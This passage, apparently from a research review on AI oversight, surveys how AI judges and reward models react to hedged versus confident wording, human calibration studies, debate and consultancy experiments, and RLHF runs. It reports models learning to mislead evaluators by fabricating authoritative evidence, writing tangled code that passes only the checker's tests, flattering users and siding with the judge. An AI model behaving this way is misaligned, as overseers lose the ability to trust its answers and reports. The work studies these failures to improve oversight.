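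Confident phrases didn't help either. GPT-4o picked the correct response 90.9% of the time when only that response sounded confident, slightly less often than when neither did. Most judges favored plain statements most, confident ones less and hedged ones least. But some of the confident responses are oddly worded. One says that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a judge might reasonably mark down as bad English.

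The effect was much larger when the judge compared two responses and both, one or neither might be correct. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8% of the time. The same judge hardly reacted to hedges when it had a reference answer. The two tests differ in other ways, but a judge with less to check against may well rely more on the wording.

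Some of EMBER's hedges arguably do change the answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up about a fifth of the hedges by frequency. A judge could read the first and last as refusals to answer, and "seems unlikely" can turn a claim into its opposite. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much judges dislike hedging itself. The researchers also tried warning the judges that such phrases might be deceptive, and asking them to reason before deciding. Both reduced the effect without removing it.

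Nine people did the first task on a sample of 100 questions, three for each style of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they have the correct answer to compare with, but not what they do when they have nothing to check against, which is what makes overseers rely on form.

### The same bias in reward models

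EMBER's judges are all from 2024 or earlier, so current judges might behave differently. The closest newer evidence is from 2026. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which supply the scores used to train other systems. One of them topped a leading public ranking of reward models at the time.

The researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. If a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, they argue, its scores should follow this order:

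$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

So a model should rate a correct answer slightly lower when it is hedged, and a wrong answer slightly higher. All five models did the opposite with wrong answers, preferring plain ones to hedged ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

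This wording avoids most of the trouble with EMBER's hedges, because nobody would read "I think the answer is X" as a refusal. The bias also matters more in a reward model than in a judge, because it can train a system to stop expressing doubt rather than just produce individual wrong verdicts. However, the five models have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models developers now use as judges.

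AI judges may also miss wording changes that do alter the claim. In the first section's tests of claims that overreach their evidence, judges usually kept the same verdict when an edit changed how strong a claim was. So a judge can punish "I'm not sure" in an answer it could check, and also fail to notice when "may improve" becomes "consistently improves". Making judges more sensitive to hedges would fix the second problem but might make the first one worse.

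### Hedged answers in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedging on questions with no answer key. They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each. Seven AI models then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each simulated interview had 10 questions chosen at random, and each model rated 20 interviews in each style.

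Confident answers scored 3.276 on average and hedged ones 2.610, which is 20% lower. (The paper reports 25.6%, which appears to be the same gap as a share of the hedged score.) All seven models rated hedged answers lower, by 1.30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the most biased, and by 0.41 for a small DeepSeek model. The models also rejected hedging candidates more often.

The researchers were mainly concerned about fairness, because women hedge slightly more than men in interviews. In one study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. For comparison, they tested answers that left out "the" and "a", as some people do when English isn't their first language. Only four of the seven models rated those answers significantly differently, so the bias against hedging was more consistent.

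Hedging also affected what the models wrote about other qualities. In a sample of 11 confident and 11 hedged interviews, Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of the candidate's answers in eight of the confident ones and none of the hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in seven confident interviews and two hedged ones. A rubric with separate marks for clarity, knowledge and confidence might therefore penalize the same hedge three times.

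Some of this gap comes from the content of the answers. When asked how they handle several projects at once, the hedging candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while the confident one also mentions using task management tools. An interviewer could prefer the second answer for the tools alone. The researchers checked by hand that the pairs were equivalent, but they published this pair as an example, so the 0.67-point gap probably overestimates the effect of hedging.

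In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had AI judges compare two summaries of the same document and explain their verdicts. They found that making a summary sound more confident reliably shifted both the verdict and the reasons given for it. They argue that having the judge go through a list of criteria isn't enough to prevent this, because it can still choose its reasons to fit a preference it already has.

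Their remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before it states a preference. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the source document, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes. This made verdicts much steadier when the researchers changed irrelevant cues. The method requires a source document to quote, though, so it would help less with an interview answer or an argument about an open question.

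### When people trust a hesitant adviser

Psychologists have run similar experiments with human judges, who usually could not check the claim. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

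Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone can't explain the reversal. Tenney and colleagues think people were judging calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched what the witness knew. The confident witness had been sure of something false, which gave people a reason to discount that witness's confidence about the accident too. The unconfident witness had signaled some doubt. The participants were college students, so a real jury might react differently.

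MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain the initial preference similarly. Without other information, people assume that confident informants are more likely to be right. Once they see evidence about an informant's calibration, they stop relying on confidence or accuracy alone. In two more experiments, people's choices between opposing witnesses depended on whether a witness had shown good calibration.

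Judging how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy takes some mental skill. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged 5 and 6 used both confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe. But only the adults lost trust in informants whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The adults' approach makes sense. Suppose two advisers each make 100 claims and get 80 right. The first always sounds certain, so each claim has an 80% chance of being right. The second hedges on 25 claims and gets 16 of those wrong. Only 4 of the other 75 are wrong, so the second adviser's unhedged claims are right about 95% of the time, and the hedged ones 36% of the time. The two advisers are equally accurate, but the second is much more useful to someone deciding which claims to check.

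People's reactions to hedges seem to depend on what else they know. They mostly ignored the wording when they had the correct answer in front of them, as in EMBER. They preferred the confident witness when they had no other information, but once they knew about a mistake, they preferred the witness who had been less sure of it.

An AI judge that scores one answer at a time is in the second situation. It can detect that an answer is hedged, but it has no record of how often the system's hedged answers are wrong. An overseer who wants to reward good calibration needs to give the judge that record, or score the system's stated probabilities against outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both require some questions whose answers eventually become known.

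### Whether AI systems' hedges carry information

A track record of hedges is useful only if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Numerical confidence can be far off by default, as it was for the model Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness. Hedges in words are harder to check because words like "probably" have no agreed numerical value.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided this problem by defining each hedge according to how each model used it. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, a reader could still learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan instructed 13 models to hedge when uncertain and collected their answers on 11 datasets. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of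 the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They defined a hedge's meaning, for each model and dataset, as the model's average confidence in the sentences containing that hedge.

These meanings applied fairly well to similar questions and less well to new kinds. For GPT-5, a hedge's meaning on one dataset predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.26 for other datasets. A model's average confidence was also often about the same whichever hedge it used, which made the hedges' meanings hard to tell apart.

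Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a kind of hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So a reader may learn something from whether this model hedges at all, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

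This measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model that gave the longer-path explanation of lift every time would count as completely confident. If it never hedged, its wording would match its confidence perfectly and still mislead the overseer.

How confident a model sounds also depends on the language it writes in. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 80% of GPT-4o's answers in Mandarin contained strongly confident wording, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak. These patterns largely match how speakers of each language express uncertainty. Differences in accuracy could explain some of the variation, but using one standard for hedging in every language would probably mislead an overseer.

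In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested a simpler skill, putting a known probability into words. They gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely it was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also chose one of seven phrases for how uncertain the estimate was. The score, from 0 to 1, mainly measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers.

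GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were close to the meanings experts give them. But it scored only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". It didn't help to give them the exact figures, which they otherwise had to work out from the 100 estimates.

The uncertainty test may be too harsh. The estimates for each event were fairly close together, with a typical spread of about 0.7 to 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might not use the whole range of phrases. Measuring the spread differently raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Its likelihood score at least suggests that a strong model can choose the right word when it has the right number. To hedge well about its own answers, it would also need accurate estimates of how likely they are to be right, and this experiment didn't test whether it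 can produce them.

### What happens when judges reward hedges

A rubric that gives credit for hedging could offset judges' default penalty for hedges, but it could just as easily overcorrect. A small bonus might cancel GPT-4o's penalty in EMBER and bring its acceptance of hedged answers back to about 93% of correct ones and 18% of wrong ones. A larger bonus would presumably make "I'm not sure" an easy way to get a wrong answer accepted. Systems in training would then learn to hedge every answer, and hedges would no longer help anyone find the doubtful ones.

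Reward models used to prefer long answers, and some newer ones that developers trained not to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested for this on school mathematics problems by pairing wrong answers with correct ones that were about 170 or 480 words long. An older reward model still favored length, but several newer ones were more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was long.

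Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bias against hedging.

| Method | Average gap between confident and hedged scores |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.666 |
| Instruction not to penalize hedging | 0.596 |
| The instruction, plus examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.516 |
| Further training on pairs of answers | 0.228 |

The last figure leaves out the two largest models, which the researchers didn't have the resources to train, and one of those had the biggest gap. For the five models they did train, the gap fell by about 59%, not the 66% you get by comparing the averages. Adding examples and reasoning to the prompt widened the gap for two of the seven models.

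A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A judge that followed the examples closely would give equal ratings to "I always take initiative" and "I try to take initiative", and to knowing Python and being "fairly comfortable" with it. Those are different claims about the candidate, so the judge would ignore information that an employer could want.

The further training has a similar weakness. It penalizes a model for scoring the two versions of an answer differently and for processing them differently internally, and it adds a small penalty on high scores. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for scoring good answers above bad ones, so a model that gave every answer a 1 would do very well on the score terms. The researchers say the method preserves meaningful distinctions, but the gap between the two versions' scores can't show that. They would also need to report how well the trained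 models still separate strong candidates from weak ones.

Fein and colleagues' method makes it easier to see how much correction is too much. They average a reward model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) over hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for hedging. For each new answer with internal activity *h*, they then remove some of that direction before the model computes its score:

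$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, and preferred hedged ones where they couldn't. This is close to what an overseer would want, since the value of a hedge now depended on whether the model could answer the question. The models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

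They also tried removing the directions for stated confidence. They added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the correct answer. A higher correlation means the model favored high confidence mostly when it was justified.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
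|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The right amount of correction depends on the model. Completely removing the directions doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two. With too much correction, the preferred label was almost unrelated to correctness. The researchers needed questions with known answers to find the best setting, and they note that most of their tests are limited to such tasks. On questions nobody can check, an overseer couldn't tell a judge that had stopped penalizing hedges from one that had begun ignoring confidence.

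### Wording that makes a claim sound testable

A form filter might reward features other than hedges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive phrases can raise AI judges' scores for wrong mathematics solutions. None of the experiments in this section varied whether a claim sounds falsifiable. The benchmark of research proposals described in the first section came closer, but it damaged the substance of the proposed tests. A judge could notice obvious damage and still give credit for any test that looks respectable.

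A direct experiment would need at least three versions of the same claim. For the longer-path explanation of lift, one version would mention no test, another would propose the smoke test, and the third would propose checking that wings with a longer upper surface produce lift, a test that couldn't expose the mistake. If a judge rated the last two equally and both above the first, it would be rewarding the mention of a test without considering what the test could show. The experiment would also need the same comparison on true claims, to find out whether the judge rejects correct answers only because they don't name a test.

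## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

An opposing debater has a reason to point out when a test is useless, which may help a judge who couldn't tell alone. Since 2022, researchers have tested how much hearing both sides helps a judge.

### Hidden passages and verified quotations

Most of the early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, which imitated an AI system that knows more than its overseer.

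In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Reading these arguments didn't make other people more accurate, even when counterarguments were added, but reading short extracts from the story did. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let human debaters and judges discuss the questions at greater length. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

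In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate each other before AI and human judges. After a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without one. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and submit the one that another model rated most convincing. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

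Later that year, Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation appeared in it. This gave the judge some reliable evidence however well the debaters wrote. A debater could still quote out of context, but then the opponent could quote the next line. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. So some of the early gains probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments. The 2022 result fits this explanation, since the extracts helped but the arguments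 didn't.

### What judge accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies compared how often judges were right after a debate and after a consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so a system trained this way would gain nothing by being honest.

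Their alternative is the agent score difference, $\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$, the measure of truth advantage from the first section. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

Accuracy is less misleading when the experimenter picks the consultant's side by flipping a coin. The average probability that the judge gives the true answer is then

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}})$$

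which is 60% if the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and can exceed 50% only if arguing for the truth works better. The formula no longer holds once the system chooses its own side, because accuracy then also depends on how often it chooses the true one. Current models usually do, but a system with other aims might not. Consultancy is also an easy rival for debate to beat, since a judge who hears one side chosen at random hears only the wrong side half the time.

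Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared several protocols on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For these results they used Brier scores instead of logarithms, so the agent score difference is twice the gap between the two probabilities.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
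| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate did best, but the gap was only 6 to 9 points larger than when the judge worked alone. Consultancy did far worse, even though its judge could ask questions. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave consultants more chances to manipulate the judge. The prompts may also have contributed, since only the consultants' prompts included the statement that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

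### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. An AI model solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for that view, so neither side has to defend something it considers wrong. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version omits the critic.

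The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that requires the solver to produce exactly the right grid. Most solutions were right, so a judge could look accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The first combines the share of the judge's approvals that are right with the share of correct solutions that it approves. The second does the same for rejections and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 0.41, the average of 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

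The table shows how many macro-F1 points debate added over consultancy and, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, how often the judge worked through the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
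| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the other two differences are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. On the programming tasks, the researchers also tried giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one, but this didn't close the gap with debate. A second consultant adds another argument for a solution, but neither consultant has the job of checking it.

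In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Hedging in EMBER, by contrast, made most judges accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer incorrect ones. A critic can name an input on which an incorrect program fails, and the judge can work through it. If the program is correct, no such input exists, so a judge who checks shouldn't be fooled by a made-up one.

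Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critique. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges also checked less when there was a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize.

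The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, and even a careful judge would have gained little from those critics. Pairing a good critic with a judge that doesn't check would show how much checking matters. The three successful pairings also used more capable models, so with only five pairings, general ability could explain the results.

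Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the rebuttals in those three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An overseer who wants one verdict per answer could skip the full debate and ask for a single critique.

The judges' scores in those pairings were also within 3 points of the critic's own. An overseer who simply believed the critic would have done about as well, which is fine if the critic is honest. These critics were free to say what they thought, and they erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections. A critic with an incentive to get correct answers rejected might invent objections constantly. The experiment doesn't test how judges would handle such a critic, or how they would handle deliberately obfuscated arguments.

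### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions about the claims they judge, whereas programming judges presumably don't care which solution is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after talking to GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. In both, GPT-4o received relevant sources and cited them.

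| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who became less accurate after talking to a consultant. The difference among skeptics was not significant.

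Rahman and colleagues also report that judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of the consultants who argued for the truth and 63% of those who argued for a falsehood, a gap of 21 points. In debate, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a gap of 40 points. If we treat these shares as the judges' probabilities, the agent score difference is 0.29 for consultancy and 0.85 for debate. So judges favored the truth somewhat even when the consultant had no opponent, but consultants who tried to talk people out of a correct answer still succeeded about half the time.

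The judges remained overconfident. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

People may also have an opinion about the AI system. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. Its answers to these questions were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

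The people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant gain. Neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. In an unplanned analysis, reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. But it also made people move less toward the model's answer in general, so they may have become less trusting without becoming much better at spotting mistakes.

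Looking for outside evidence doesn't always correct this bias. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Debaters who don't believe their own arguments

Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. But a debater who defends a wrong answer may believe it, and then the debater isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of belief with questions that have no agreed answer. One is whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They kept 145 questions on which each of four models gave a stable answer when the wording changed, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku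 as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This may be because insincere arguments are weaker, or because the judge shared the models' views. When both debaters argued at the same time, Haiku favored the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If Haiku shares a model's view that the teacher should report the cheating, that model has an easier job when it argues for reporting.

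The researchers then had GPT-5 compare individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. For all four models, GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence. A filter that rewarded clarity would therefore have favored the arguments the models didn't believe, even though the debate judge more often preferred the ones they did believe.

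The two results come from different judges doing different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as people's lies often are, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems. A model may also need to explain more when it defends the less obvious side.

Before some debates, the researchers told each model that the judge held the opposite view and let it choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side. To win, a model may therefore argue for whatever the judge already thinks, and if both debaters do this, the judge may never hear the other view. Debate protocols usually prevent this by assigning opposite sides.

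Debate can also add features of form that a single answer doesn't have. When the debaters took turns, Haiku favored the one who spoke second in nearly every matchup. The second speaker gets an extra chance to reply and the last word, but neither makes a claim more likely to be true.

Tone could also affect judges' decisions. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one small model explained a true answer neutrally while another forcefully defended a false one. AI judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Because the false answer always got the forceful tone, the experiment can't show whether the judges were responding to the tone or to the claim. Repeating it with the tones swapped could help distinguish the two.

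### A persuasive adviser without an opponent

Most people who ask an AI system for advice hear only one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge such an adviser over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

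In one experiment, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued for a false answer to a question the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many participants switched to the false answer.

| Assistant's record | Participants learned the right answers | Participants didn't learn them |
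|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. That difference is not significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more convincing, but there was no sign that people trusted the assistant less because of its record. In another experiment without feedback, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and each assistant persuaded about 90% of them.

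This agrees with the witness experiments, in which people stopped trusting a confident witness after learning of a mistake. It also shows how much an overseer depends on someone else to reveal mistakes. Participants without feedback often resisted false claims in the early conversations, but still trusted the assistant just as much in the last one.

Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to estimate how much more persuasive AI assistants were when they argued for the truth. This truth advantage was only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Most of the 17-point advantage came from people whose first answer was right, since they were harder to talk out of it. The truth advantage seems to depend on what the judge already knows, which is a problem for oversight because overseers mostly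 need help with questions they can't answer.

Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge in these experiments. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers drawn from the other participants. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that fell just short of significance. The human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%, respectively. The adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time, so people reached the right answer about 58% of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 66% after talking to another person.

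Carro and colleagues' results suggest that some of an AI system's truth advantage may come from arguing for what it believes, since a capable model usually believes the true answer. Jones and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects for AI assistants, but they could for human advisers, because many of the advisers had answered the question wrongly. These advisers were about equally persuasive when they argued for their own first answer (50%) and against it (48%). They did worst, at 26%, when they had chosen the true answer but had to argue for a false one.

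The researchers also looked for persuasive strategies in 3,563 conversations. The AI assistants used mathematics and general scientific principles more often when they argued for true answers, so these features carried some information about truth. But neither predicted whether people would be persuaded, while flattery and misleading statements did. The assistants may have flattered people for agreeing, but flattery in an assistant's first message also predicted success. The researchers didn't assign the strategies at random, so this doesn't prove that flattery changed anyone's mind.

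### Why more persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with more persuasive debaters, while Jones and colleagues found that people did worse with a more persuasive adviser. The main difference is probably that the debaters faced an opponent. Jones and colleagues tested something close to consultancy, where no one argues the other side, and Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse with more persuasive consultants.

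A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose arguments for a claim raise a judge's log-odds of accepting it by *s*, equally persuasive arguments against it lower them by *s*, and the log-odds also rise by 1 if the claim is true or fall by 1 if it is false. In a debate the two *s* terms cancel, leaving only the effect of the truth, but in a consultancy there is no opponent to cancel the consultant's *s*.

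| Persuasiveness (*s*) | Consultant believed when right | Consultant believed when wrong | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 52% | 73% |

This explains why persuasiveness does harm in consultancy and not in debate, but it doesn't explain why persuasiveness improved accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. Accuracy improves only if the effect of the truth grows as the debaters get better. Verified quotations could cause this, because a better debater finds better quotations and the story usually contains more support for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters gave the truth a larger advantage. Their judge could redo the arithmetic, and no passage was hidden from it.

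Jones and colleagues' participants had much less to check. The researchers told them not to use outside sources and didn't pay them for being right, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes. An opponent might not help such judges much if both sides can explain the physics equally convincingly. Arguing for the truth would then give a debater almost no advantage, and the judge would be right about half the time however good the debaters were.

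Jones and colleagues propose trying Khan and colleagues' debate format on questions like their own. A fuller experiment would vary whether judges hear one side or two and whether they have evidence they can verify. It should use questions the judges are unsure about. If hearing both sides helps only the judges with evidence they can verify, debate would not solve the problem of judging arguments by their form when no such evidence exists.

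## Training experiments in which a system learns to satisfy its judge

Most of the debaters and consultants in the previous section were not trained on their judges' decisions. Those experiments measure how often a judge accepts the wrong arguments a system happens to produce. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts only 2% of wrong answers, because it overrates some odd phrase that few answers contain. On a fixed set of answers, this judge looks excellent. Now a system in training makes 16 attempts at a question that is too hard for it, and all 16 are wrong. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶). If it does, the training algorithm makes answers like the accepted one more likely, so the next 16 attempts will probably include more of them. Unlike Contestant in strategic classification,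 the system doesn't need to know the judge's rule in advance, nor does it need to intend to deceive anyone.

### More convincing to people but no more correct

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people who check the model's answers.

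The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after training.

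| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers people approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last two columns cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. People also worked about as hard as before. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

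In the first run, people probably also rejected more correct answers after training. Their verdicts were wrong for 42.9% of answers before training and 58.5% after it, an increase of 15.6 points, but approvals rose by only 6.0 points. If the model was right equally often before and after training, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved must have risen by 10.8 points, and the share that were correct but rejected by 4.8 points. The other two runs show almost no increase in rejected correct answers.

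On the passage questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers had better form. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and some of the evidence it made up was irrelevant. The trained model stayed consistent and made up evidence that sounded authoritative, including statistics.

The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. The trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. A filter that rewarded clarity might therefore have caught the bad programs but not the bad arguments.

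Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and false passes increased much less, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, this reward did not encourage explanations that would have helped people recognize a correct answer, and the model's arguments often left them unsure.

### Training on a rubric

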